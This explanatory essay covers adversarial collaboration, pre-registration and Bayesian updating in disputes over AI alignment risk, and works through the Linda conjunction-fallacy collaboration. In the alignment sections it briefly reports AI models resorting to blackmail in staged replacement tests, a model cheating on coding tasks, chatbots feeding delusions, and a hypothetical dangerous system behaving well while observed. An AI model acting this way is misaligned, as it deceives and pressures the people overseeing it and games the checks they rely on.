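# Adversarial collaborations and pre-registered predictions in disputes about AI alignment

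## What adversarial collaboration and pre-registration are meant to fix

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views design and run a study together, often with a neutral arbiter. Pre-registration means recording predictions, methods and analysis in a fixed, dated form before the results exist. Both practices spread through psychology in the early twenty-first century. Pre-registration was meant mainly to guard against unreliable findings, and adversarial collaboration was meant to resolve long-running disputes. In the 2020s researchers and forecasters began to try versions of both on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals people want them to, and on the larger question of whether advanced AI will lead to a catastrophe.

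In disputes about AI alignment, each camp tends to explain a new result by its own theory, and nobody changes their mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, listed cases of AI misbehavior in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The list includes models that blackmailed people in staged tests, a model that cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that fed their users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares think these cases are what one would expect if training leaves AI systems with "alien drives" that only mostly coincide with helpfulness. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went through the same list and argued that these are recognizably human failings, which fit a "human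 drives" theory better. They also accuse the pessimists of explaining data only after the fact. That charge is fair to raise, but it also applies to their own reading, since they offered the "human drives" theory in reply to a list that already existed.

People can sincerely accept a test and then sincerely reject its result. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who gave adversarial collaboration its name, explains why in his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*. People normally reason forward, from a theory to its consequences. To object to a well-chosen test in advance, a theorist would have to think of some complication in the theory that lets it escape the test. That is hard, so the theorist agrees that the test is fair. Once the result is in, the theorist can work backward from it to a slightly altered theory, which is much easier. Kahneman calls this the "15 IQ point benefit" and admits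 he has benefited from it himself. People in this position feel that they were wrong to think the experiment proved anything, not that they were wrong about the world.

### Fixing the question and the prediction

Before opponents can design a joint test, they have to find out what they disagree about. People in AI circles usually call this a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's view on a larger question. The entry for the term on the online forum LessWrong, by Bensinger, Raemon and gjm, gives the example of someone who sees and feels water falling from the sky and believes that it is raining, but would give up that belief on learning that it was all a dream. "Am I dreaming?" is then a crux. The larger disputed question is called the ultimate question, for example whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or something comparably final) by 2100.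 A joint test is much more useful if both sides share the crux, because otherwise one side can lose the test and have no reason to change its view on the ultimate question.

Pre-registration prevents researchers from revising their predictions with hindsight. As *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes it, researchers specify the design and analysis, post the plan where others can find it before they observe the outcomes, and afterward report every analysis they planned. A team testing a drug might register that it will count heart attacks after one year. If headaches fall but heart attacks do not, the team cannot present headaches as the outcome it set out to measure. *The preregistration revolution* calls building a hypothesis from data one has already seen "postdiction." Science needs postdiction too, but it should not be mistaken for the test of a prediction.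 Because of hindsight bias, researchers can easily make this mistake in good faith.

*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* points out that researchers often confuse registering a prediction with registering an analysis plan. A prediction clarifies where a hypothesis came from, while an analysis plan clarifies how the evidence was produced. In a dispute between camps, the prediction matters more, because a team can follow a flawless analysis plan without anyone having said which theory the result would count against. According to *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, a registered claim has more inferential value the more specific and falsifiable it is, as when it predicts a range for the size of an effect. Almost no experiment could refute a claim as vague as "AI models will sometimes misbehave."

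Precise predictions need resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a prediction came true. These were missing from a 2026 poll on alignment controversies by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that works on building compassion into AI systems. One statement in the poll was that benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) will become useless because models recognize when they are being evaluated. A commenter replied that it matters whether this means 90 percent of benchmarks or 99.9 percent, today's benchmarks or future ones, and how useless they have to become. Depending on the definitions, the commenter's answers across the poll could range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The commenter advised making each question precise enough for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, to publish. In its report on the results, CaML accepted that confusion over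 terms seemed to be adding to the disagreement. Some apparent clashes of worldview in this field are probably only confusion of this kind.

### Why one side should not write the test alone

A researcher can pre-register everything and still convince nobody on the other side. *Keep your enemies close* argues that the rules of open science cannot stop scholars from choosing definitions and measures that protect their favorite theory from rejection. For example, an optimist about AI could register a study that measures "alignment" by asking a chatbot polite questions, find excellent alignment, and report it transparently, but no pessimist would have agreed to the measure. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, see the same weakness in any reform that relies on a like-minded team to be objective by itself. They propose including people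 with opposing views in the design, analysis and interpretation.

Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, breaks adversarial collaboration into four steps: the adversaries identify exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would resolve it, gather that evidence together, and publish jointly regardless of who turns out to be right. The arbiter is a neutral person whom both sides trust. In Kahneman's version, the arbiter also keeps a record of what each side committed to, which matters because adversaries do argue afterward about exactly what they predicted.

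*Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* (Diehl, Revers and colleagues, 2025), a study of campus speech, combined adversarial collaboration with pre-registration. Two of its authors had published controversial work on the subject, two disagreed with that work's conclusions, and a fifth served as referee. The first pair, the proponents, expected students to support restrictions mainly out of hostility to conservative views. The critics expected students to care about academic standards and harm to vulnerable groups. Both sides registered their predictions before students rated descriptions of invented campus talks whose features varied at random. A conservative viewpoint raised support for canceling a talk by 31 percentage points, which strongly supported the proponents' prediction. But students also objected more to a journalist's opinion than to a professor's research (7 points)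 and more to talks with a policy recommendation (also 7), as the critics had predicted. Contrary to the critics' prediction, complaints from campus groups did not affect support for canceling.

Students might still have had a prosocial motive for rejecting conservative statements if they assumed that such statements do more harm. In an ordinary controversy, somebody would have made this argument in a rejoinder. Here the team ran a second experiment that spelled out the potential harm of both progressive and conservative statements. Describing the harm raised support for canceling by 4 points, while a conservative viewpoint still raised it by 20.

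The proponents had also registered that they would regard 20 percent support for a restriction as a problem. For research with a conservative slant and no policy advice attached, the results fell on both sides of that threshold, with 23 percent of students willing to cancel the talk and 19 percent willing to withdraw a teaching offer. The threshold was somewhat arbitrary, as Diehl and colleagues say, but choosing it beforehand meant that nobody could move it to 15 or 25 after seeing the results.

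### Scoring forecasts

Many disputed claims concern events that researchers can't stage in a laboratory. Forecasting tournaments can be used for these claims. People give probabilities for a common set of questions, and the organizers score them once the answers are known. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes one that the US intelligence community's research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013, with more than 200 questions on matters such as oil prices and leadership changes in Russia and Zimbabwe.

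The organizers used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90 percent gets (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.9² = 0.81 if it does not. A forecaster who says 50 percent gets 0.25 either way.

Tetlock and colleagues note that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent. A pundit who uses the phrase can claim to have meant 90 percent if the event occurs and 10 percent if it doesn't, which would score an excellent 0.01 whichever happens. Forecasters whose predictions fail can also say that the event almost happened or that it still will. If a prediction has a number, a deadline and resolution criteria, none of these defenses can change its score.

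The winning team in that tournament, the Good Judgment Project, put the top 2 percent of its forecasters into elite teams each year. These were the first superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. Their accuracy did not fall back toward the average from one year to the next, although skeptics had warned that their luck would run out. In the second year they beat the accuracy goals that the sponsor had set for the fourth.

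### Debates, bets, tournaments and joint experiments

People often speak of all these exercises as ways to "settle" an argument, but they settle rather different things.

Debate can expose a contradiction, clarify a definition or identify the crux of a disagreement, and it suits disputes about values, which experiments do not settle. Its record on matters of fact is poor, and debaters do not have to say what evidence would count against them. Kahneman complains that published critiques usually caricature the opposing position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare total victory. By the time of his lecture, one critic had been attacking his work for 37 years.

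Bets do force that, up to a point. If one person puts the chance of an event at 70 percent and another at 30, an even-money bet appeals to both, but they must first agree on a date and resolution criteria. Still, a single outcome depends on luck as well as judgment, because events with a true probability of 30 percent happen three times in ten. The loser also owes money but need not concede anything about the ultimate question. Tetlock and colleagues therefore propose "reputational bets", in which each camp agrees beforehand to adjust its confidence in its own position according to the result. In their example, defenders and critics of the concept of general intelligence could have agreed, before seeing any tournament data, to move toward each other's view depending on whether scores on a standard intelligence test predicted forecasting accuracy.

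A tournament measures how well forecasters predict, and it reduces the role of luck by asking many questions. It can establish that one group judges the near future better than another. It is harder to tell from the scores why that group is better or whether its theory of the world is true, and only resolved questions have scores. Someone who has been right about oil prices deserves a hearing on AI in 2100, but it takes further argument to show that their skill carries over.

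Of the four, only the jointly designed experiment tests the theories themselves, and it is also the most demanding. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* observes that both groups have to want it, and that one or two shared experiments will not end a decade-long debate. Requiring every theory to make a prediction also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from a joint test of theories of consciousness, explains that a theory may need auxiliary assumptions (background assumptions, such as that a certain measure works) before it predicts anything about an experiment built around a rival. Its supporters then have low confidence in that prediction and can dismiss its failure. The compromise experiment may also test something peripheral to all the theories. Parker doubts that the method suits conflicts in which facts and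 values are hard to separate, as they often are in arguments about how much risk a society should accept.

Participants seem to be satisfied with adversarial collaborations. Isch and colleagues heard from 29 scholars in 13 such projects and found that they rarely abandoned their original theory, though many came to see more precisely where it held. Everyone who answered had finished or nearly finished a project, so the results probably make adversarial collaborations look more successful than they usually are.

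### What AI optimists and pessimists disagree about

"Optimist" and "pessimist" are crude labels for a wide range of opinion. Roughly, pessimists think that an AI system much more capable than humans would by default escape control and do catastrophic harm. Optimists expect developers to handle the dangers as engineers have handled those of other technologies. Three disagreements account for most of the difference between the two groups.

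One dispute is about what training produces. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its numerical parameters until its behavior scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the If Anyone Builds It site, argue that this shapes surface behavior and leaves the underlying drives unknown. They compare it to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented birth control. Barnett and colleagues reject the comparison because natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little of what a brain ends up containing, whereas training adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They think upbringing is a better analogy, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will predictably grow up to condemn it. The two camps also disagree about which evidence to use. Yudkowsky and Soares think that strange and high-pressure situations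 reveal a system's real drives, while Barnett and colleagues think that inputs designed to break a model are a poor guide to how future systems will act. If either camp designed an experiment alone, the other would reject its test conditions before it produced any data.

They also disagree about whether warning signs will come in time to be useful. Pessimists argue that people can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to do fatal damage, and that after that the ideas have to work on the first try. Optimists point to the record of finding and fixing problems. When Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran staged tests in which a model faced replacement or a conflict over its goals, models from every developer tested resorted at least sometimes to harmful acts such as blackmail. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress against misbehavior in the original blackmail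 tests, although its researchers still find other worrying conduct in new simulated settings. An optimist will conclude that such problems can be fixed with effort. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* takes the more worried view that these were the easy cases, because people could readily verify that the models were misaligned. Yudkowsky and Soares go further and warn that lessons from today's models may not carry over to much smarter systems at all. If that is true, it limits what any present experiment could show.

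The remaining disagreement is over how fast capabilities will grow. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle stage in which AI systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they rely on that stage for noticing and correcting mistakes. They say Microsoft is already in such a position, because nobody could easily shut it down but it could not take over the world. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* adds that AI systems of roughly human ability could do much of the alignment work themselves, with each generation building a slightly more capable successor that people can still trust. Both arguments would be much weaker if growth were abrupt. Gradual growth would not similarly weaken the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons, which will roast their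 keepers once fully mature whether they grew up quickly or slowly. So the speed of progress, which is among the easier things to measure, is much more of a crux for the optimists than for their best-known opponents.

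## How far one result can move people who start far apart

Suppose optimists and pessimists did agree on a test, on how to run it and on what each outcome would mean. They could still finish further apart than they began. This follows from Bayes' rule, the formula for how a consistent reasoner changes a probability when evidence arrives. The probability a person gives a claim before seeing a piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterward is the posterior. The rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 25 percent becomes odds of 1 to 3:

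posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A result that would occur half the time if the claim were true, and one time in 200 if it were false, has a ratio of 100.

### The same evidence from two starting points

Suppose an optimist gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 0.1 percent and a pessimist gives it 25 percent. Both then accept that a new result favors the pessimist with a likelihood ratio of 100, which would be very strong evidence in most fields. The optimist's odds go from 1:999 to 100:999, or about 9 percent, and the pessimist's go from 1:3 to 100:3, or about 97 percent. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 88.

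| Likelihood ratio | Optimist | Pessimist | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 0.3 |
| 1/10 | 0.01% | 3.2% | 3.2 |
| 1 (no evidence) | 0.1% | 25% | 24.9 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 76.9% | 75.9 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 97.1% | 88.0 |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 99.7% | 49.7 |
| 19,000 | 95.0% | 99.98% | 5.0 |

The gap is widest, at about 90 points, when the ratio is near 55, and it returns to its original size only when the ratio reaches about 3,000. Bringing the optimist to 95 percent (odds of 19 to 1) takes a ratio of 19 × 999, or roughly 19,000.

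Evidence against the claim closes the gap far more effectively. With a ratio of 1/100, the pessimist drops to about 0.3 percent and the optimist to 0.001 percent, leaving almost no difference. Multiplying both people's odds by the same ratio does not move their probabilities by the same number of percentage points. The pessimist's odds start at 333 times the optimist's and stay at that multiple whatever the two of them see together. That factor can amount to a fraction of a point near 0 or 100 percent and to 90 points in the middle of the scale. Both people start in the lower half, so reassuring evidence moves them toward 0, where the factor makes little difference in percentage points. Alarming evidence has to move the optimist across the whole middle of the scale after the pessimist has already crossed it. For a pair who started at 75 and 99.9 percent, alarming evidence would close the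 gap more easily than reassuring evidence.

A small gap in percentage points can still matter. A 1 in 300 chance of human extinction would justify far more spending on prevention than a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the ratio between the two odds is exactly the same as it was at the beginning.

### A ceiling on what any result can prove

So far the two people have agreed about the likelihood ratio, but in practice people often disagree about it. Suppose a model sabotages its replacement in a staged test. The pessimist thinks this is four times as probable if AI systems are on course to be dangerous as if they are not. The optimist thinks a model would do it either way, perhaps because it is imitating stories about rogue machines. The optimist's ratio is therefore 1, and the result doesn't change the optimist's estimate of the danger.

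The probability q that such a person gives to seeing the result even if the claim is false limits how far they can move. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by q. The numerator cannot be more than 1, so the ratio cannot be more than 1/q. If the optimist thinks there is a 5 percent chance of getting the alarming result for some innocent reason, the ratio is at most 20, and the optimist's 0.1 percent can rise to at most about 2 percent. To reach 95 percent, the optimist would have to put q below about one in 19,000, and few people are that sure of any experiment.

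A larger sample cannot remove doubt about the experiment as a whole. Suppose the optimist sees a 5 percent chance that the measure has a flaw that would make every trial positive. If the measure is sound, each trial is certain to be positive when the claim is true and has a 10 percent chance of being positive when it is false. If the optimist were sure the measure was sound, three positive trials would give a likelihood ratio of 1,000 and ten would give ten billion. With a 5 percent chance of the flaw, the ratio is 6.9 after one positive trial, 16.8 after two and 19.6 after three, and it never reaches 20. Separate studies can provide stronger evidence if their possible flaws are unrelated. Two studies with a limit of 20 each have a combined limit of 400.

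The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through an extreme case in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. In a published experiment on extrasensory perception, Gloria Stewart guessed 37,100 cards, each with a one-in-five chance of being right. By luck alone she should have guessed about 7,420 correctly, plus or minus 77, but she reportedly got 9,410. If chance and telepathy were the only possible explanations, this result would make the probability of telepathy a decimal starting with more than a hundred nines. Jaynes remained unconvinced because recording errors, selective reporting or a hidden mirror would explain the figures just as well, and he had considered each of these more likely than telepathy before seeing the result. More trials of the same kind would only have made him more suspicious of the experiment.

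Jaynes also describes how other researchers at first disbelieved him and a colleague when they found a way of analyzing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought a claim of a 50 percent improvement would have been accepted easily. Free software eventually won people over by letting doubters run the method on data they chose themselves. Those tests removed an explanation that the doubters had taken seriously, though they didn't add much to the sample.

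Under some assumptions, additional agreement can reduce confidence. In *Too good to be true* (2016), Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues modeled a police line-up in which the procedure itself might be faulty. Derek Abbott, a co-author, explains in *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) that the case against a suspect is strong after three witnesses have picked the same person, but that each further identification weakens it. Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long unanimous run is improbable even when the suspect is guilty, and a biased line-up becomes the better explanation. Abbott adds that this would not apply to witnesses the suspect had held hostage for a month, since they would all know the face. A blog post also called *Too good to be true* accepts most of this but disputes the claim that a large enough unanimous group is no better than a random guess, and suggests that the claim may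 depend on assuming that witnesses are independent. That objection seems reasonable, since how far confidence falls depends on how often honest witnesses err and whether they err together, whereas the 1/q ceiling does not require independence.

### Whether talk and more data bring agreement

Two classic theorems describe conditions under which people who disagree will end up agreeing. Aumann (1976) shows in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior but different private information, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition because each person must know the other's posterior, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

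His example is a coin of unknown bias. Both people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If they had made several tosses and neither knew how many the other had made, one exchange might not be enough, but they would keep revising and reporting their numbers until they matched.

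The exchange works because the probabilities carry information about evidence. Aumann says that reconciling probabilities makes no sense if the difference lies in "innate" priors. He also admits that people who respect each other do "disagree heartily", and suggests that each may suspect the other of systematic biases. An AI optimist and an AI pessimist who have read the same papers and argued for years have probably exchanged most of what they know. If they still disagree, either their priors differ or they do not trust each other's reasoning, and exchanging probabilities again will not resolve the disagreement.

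In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied two people who start with different priors and watch the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* gives their theorem's condition as absolute continuity, which in its two-way form means that neither person gives zero probability to anything the other thinks possible. Under this condition, both can be certain that their forecasts of the rest of the stream will merge, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero.

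The lecture illustrates merging with two people who initially put the chance of heads at 11 and 89 percent, then watch a coin that lands heads 65 percent of the time. (Strictly, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias.) After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one point apart, but they still differ by 23 points on some event involving the coin's whole future. If each had started out certain of a different bias, they would never have merged.

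Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem as agreement among rational people who are "not too opinionated". The optimist at 0.1 percent and the pessimist at 25 percent both qualify, since neither has ruled anything out. But the theorem sets no time limit for agreement, and it concerns forecasts of the data. Two people could come to make the same predictions about every future experiment on AI models and still disagree about whether the results point to a catastrophe.

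*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) examines this second gap. In its model, two people see the same unlimited series of signals about which of two states the world is in, but each is a little unsure how the signals relate to the states. For example, one person expects a certain signal about 70 percent of the time if state A holds, and the other expects it about 75 percent of the time. Each also assigns a tiny probability to the signals being uninformative. If the signal's frequency settles at 70 percent, the first person concludes that the state is A. For the second, 70 percent is outside the narrow range that an informative signal should produce, so that person concludes that the signals are uninformative and returns to their prior.

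Each of them can foresee this, and each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not. If their priors were 1/3 and 2/3, their final beliefs will differ by at least about 1/3 however the signals turn out. The ceiling from the previous section also applies here. However many signals arrive, each person's likelihood ratio stays finite, and it depends on how probable that person thought the observed frequency would be in each state.

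Acemoglu and colleagues give an example from arms inspection. Nuclear residue at one site in a country is strong evidence of a secret weapons program, and residue at three sites is close to conclusive. But if inspectors found residue at every site, most people would suspect that the detector was faulty.

The paper's main theorem is that for any model in which people would eventually agree, some arbitrarily small uncertainty about the signals is enough to keep them apart. Not every small uncertainty has this effect. In one standard version of the model, the result depends on how quickly the probability a person assigns to a signal frequency drops as that frequency gets further from the one they expect. If it drops steeply, as in a normal distribution, people still eventually agree. If it drops slowly, so that the person takes big surprises about the signals seriously, they do not. The paper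 also proves that two people with very little such uncertainty can hold nearly the same beliefs for a long time before they diverge. This medium-run agreement might be enough for a dispute that has to be useful to policy within a few years.

### When the same result pushes people in opposite directions

Psychologists call it belief polarization when two people with opposing views see the same evidence and both become more confident. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that this can follow from Bayes' rule, though many have treated it as plainly irrational. For example, two spectators might glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith has white concludes that Smith is the better player, while the one who thinks Smith has black concludes that Jones is. The likelihood ratio for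 Smith being the better player is above 1 for the first spectator and below 1 for the second, even though both saw the same board.

Jern and colleagues also identify when the same evidence can move two people apart even though they agree on how all the relevant factors fit together and differ only in their priors. If other factors affect the evidence only through the disputed hypothesis, both people must move in the same direction. They can move apart if another factor affects the evidence by a different route.

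The best-known experiment on polarization gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more confident in their original views. In one explanation from Jern and colleagues, Alice is 80 percent sure that the penalty deters crime, and also 80 percent sure that most experts think otherwise. She assumes that studies are 90 percent reliable when the expert consensus is right and no better than a coin toss when it is wrong, since researchers then bend their results toward what they believe. Bob makes the same assumption about studies but holds the opposite views on both deterrence and the consensus. The mixed evidence moves Alice from 80 to about 88 percent and Bob from 20 to about 12, because each has a consistent reason to dismiss the unwelcome study.

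Another case they discuss is closer to the dispute over AI misbehavior. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a breakdown that operators had safely contained, and each side became more confident in its original view of whether nuclear power is safe. Someone who thinks breakdowns are normal and containing them is what matters will find the account reassuring, while someone who thinks a safe plant does not break down will find it alarming. A similar difference in assumptions may explain the opposing readings of Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which the models misbehaved and the company then reported substantial progress.

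Jern and colleagues offer these as possible explanations and do not claim that the participants reasoned this way. Their own experiment partly supports the idea. They asked 417 people to diagnose an imaginary patient from two contradictory test results, after showing them figures on how common each disease was. Among participants who first had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent became more confident when Bayes' rule implied they should, compared with 22 percent in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response in the same situation was to become less confident, contrary to Bayes' rule.

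This approach does not, however, excuse predictable polarization. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must equal their best estimate of their future rational opinion. Anyone who expects to be more worried after the next experiment, whatever it finds, should already be more worried. Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will drift. Dorst argues that such drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. If so, opponents who agree beforehand on what each outcome will mean remove one of the conditions under which they could reasonably drift apart.

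### Auxiliary assumptions share the blame

The further factors that let people move apart are usually auxiliary assumptions. An experiment always tests a theory together with assumptions about the instruments, the sample and much else, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. Philosophers associate this general problem with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

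Bayes' rule determines how much a failed prediction should lower confidence in a theory and in the measure used to test it. Suppose a researcher is 90 percent sure of a theory and 60 percent sure that a new measure works, and that the two together guarantee a certain result. If either is wrong, the result is a coin toss. If the result fails to appear, confidence in the measure falls from 60 percent to 13, but confidence in the theory falls only from 90 percent to 78. A researcher who blames the measure is therefore reasoning correctly. The effect on the theory depends largely on work done before the experiment. If the researcher had checked the measure first and was 99 percent sure of it, the same failure would lower confidence in the theory from 90 percent to about 8.

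### A working definition of "decisive"

A result is decisive for two people if it leaves both above 95 percent or both below 5 percent on a question, based on likelihood ratios that each wrote down before seeing the result and still stands by afterward. These thresholds are a convention, and the two could choose others in advance. Their ratios can differ, as long as each is strong enough given that person's prior. The definition applies to one question at a time, so a result can be decisive on a crux but barely change their beliefs about the ultimate question. That depends on the crux's value of information, which is how much a person expects its answer to change their belief about the ultimate question.

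If the optimist starts at 0.1 percent and the pessimist at 25, a decisive result in favor of catastrophe needs a likelihood ratio of 19,000 by the optimist's estimates. A decisive result against it needs to cut the pessimist's odds by a factor of only about 6.3, but the ceiling applies in this direction too. If the pessimist thinks a dangerous system would have an even chance of passing the test anyway, for example by behaving well while it is weak or under observation, a pass can at most halve the pessimist's odds, which lowers their estimate from 25 to 14 percent. For a pass to be decisive, the pessimist must believe that a dangerous system would pass less than about 16 percent of the time. A result that isn't decisive can still be useful, for example if it raises the optimist's estimate ninetyfold, from 0.1 to 9 percent.

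Designing a study jointly can reduce many of the problems with likelihoods and auxiliary assumptions. Each side can list in advance the innocent explanations it would otherwise raise after losing, and the team can then rule them out or test them separately. Cutting the chance of a false alarm from 5 percent to 0.5 percent means a positive result can multiply the odds by up to 200 instead of 20.

Joint design cannot do the same for priors. Opponents who work together may find that part of their difference comes from evidence only one side had seen, and they can share that evidence. Any remaining difference will carry through the experiment unchanged, as a factor of 333 does here. Evidence can overcome that difference only if enough of it accumulates. For this optimist, four studies with a likelihood ratio of 12 each would be enough, if the studies shared no possible flaws.

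## Kahneman, Hertwig and Mellers: the method's origin in psychology and its record since

Psychologists have designed experiments together with their opponents since at least the 1980s, so there is some record of how such collaborations turn out. The best-known case began with a puzzle about an imaginary woman, Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, and as a student she worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In experiments that Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky published in the early 1980s, most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

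That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Psychologists call the mistake the conjunction fallacy. Kahneman and Tversky attributed it to representativeness, meaning that people judge how closely Linda resembles the typical member of a category and report that resemblance as a probability. She resembles a typical feminist bank teller much more than a typical bank teller.

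### What the two sides disagreed about

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that errors like this shrink or vanish if the question is about frequencies. He and Ralph Hertwig told people about 200 women who fit Linda's description and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were both bank tellers and active feminists. When the same people answered both questions, the fallacy disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that seeing the two questions together alerts people to the rule. They gave each question to a separate group, and the average estimate for "bank tellers and active feminists" was again higher than the one for "bank tellers".

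Hertwig suspected that people were interpreting "and" differently from its meaning in probability theory, where it refers to the overlap between two categories. Someone who says "we invited friends and colleagues" means everyone in either category, and a person who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" that way is correct to give it a larger number than "bank tellers". Hertwig tested this in Munich with groups of 30 students. Out of 1,000 women like Linda, their average estimate for bank tellers was 132. For the combined category, the average was 337 with the "and" wording but only 125 when the phrase was "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Of the students who saw the "and" version, 30 percent asked which meaning to use.

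Kahneman granted that "and" can be ambiguous but did not believe that participants in his own study had misread it. He thought "who are" worked because it is nearly an instruction to think of a subset. The Munich data fitted both explanations, so the two men needed a phrase on which their predictions differed. Hertwig offered "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which he considered unambiguous, and expected the fallacy to vanish. Kahneman accepted the phrase and expected the fallacy to persist. He also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and" to misread, and predicted the fallacy there too. Both men expected the fallacy to vanish with "who are".

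### The three experiments

Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported three experiments with the same basic design. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda belonged to a category, and each group judged a different category. A second story described James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family, who sounds like an artist but not like a Republican. The conjunction fallacy occurs when the average estimate for the combined category is higher than the average for the unlikely category alone.

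| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Linda: "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Linda: "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Linda: "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |
| James: Republicans | 28.9 | 19.8 | 12.7 |
| James: "and" | 33.1 | 42.7 | 22.9 |
| James: "and are" | 32.0 | 20.0 | 21.4 |
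| James: "who are" | 26.5 | 24.0 | – |

The two sides designed Experiment 1 together. Each group of about 108 Ohio State students judged one of these categories and an unrelated "filler", such as high school teachers. For Linda, Kahneman was right about "and are", which produced almost exactly the same average as "and", and about "feminist bank tellers", which averaged 32.3. Both men were wrong about "who are". For James, no phrase produced the fallacy, not even plain "and".

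The team began to suspect that the fillers were the reason. James's filler was "unemployed", and participants thought more people like James were unemployed (55) than were artists (41). This seemed to push the other estimates closer together. The estimates for artists and Republicans were only 12 points apart, compared with 33.5 for feminists and bank tellers, so an estimate for the combined category had a much smaller range in which to fall between them.

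Hertwig therefore proposed dropping the fillers in Experiment 2. With about 96 students per group, the fallacy remained for "and" but disappeared for "and are" and "who are". The same pattern appeared for Linda, James and a third character, Bill. Hertwig had predicted this pattern for Experiment 1.

Kahneman then guessed that people who see only one category stop and analyze its wording, whereas people who compare several judge by resemblance. For Experiment 3 he proposed five fillers and asked participants to rank all the categories before estimating anything. About 40 Berkeley students per group took part, and the fallacy reappeared with both the "and" and "and are" wordings, for James as well as Linda.

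Each man's predictions came true in the experiment he had proposed. Each could have published his own experiment separately as a refutation of the other, but by working together they learned that the answer depended on the fillers, which neither had thought important. The evidence on why fillers matter is weaker, because Experiment 3 changed the number of fillers, the instructions and the university at once, and its groups were less than half the size of the earlier ones.

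### What each still claimed

Kahneman concluded that Experiments 1 and 3 had "conclusively rejected" the idea that ambiguity causes the fallacy. He called the result of Experiment 2 a complete surprise and admitted that he had come up with his explanation afterward, but the explanation did make new predictions. If isolation works by making people think analytically, a distracting mental task should bring the fallacy back in Experiment 2, and reading the items aloud should weaken it in Experiment 1.

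Hertwig agreed that ambiguity had mattered less than he thought in Experiments 1 and 3. He still considered it a good explanation of Experiment 2, in which only the ambiguous "and" produced the fallacy. He was more suspicious of the fillers. Between Experiments 2 and 3, the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21 to 14, while the estimate for "and are" hardly changed. The choice of fillers could apparently make the fallacy appear or disappear.

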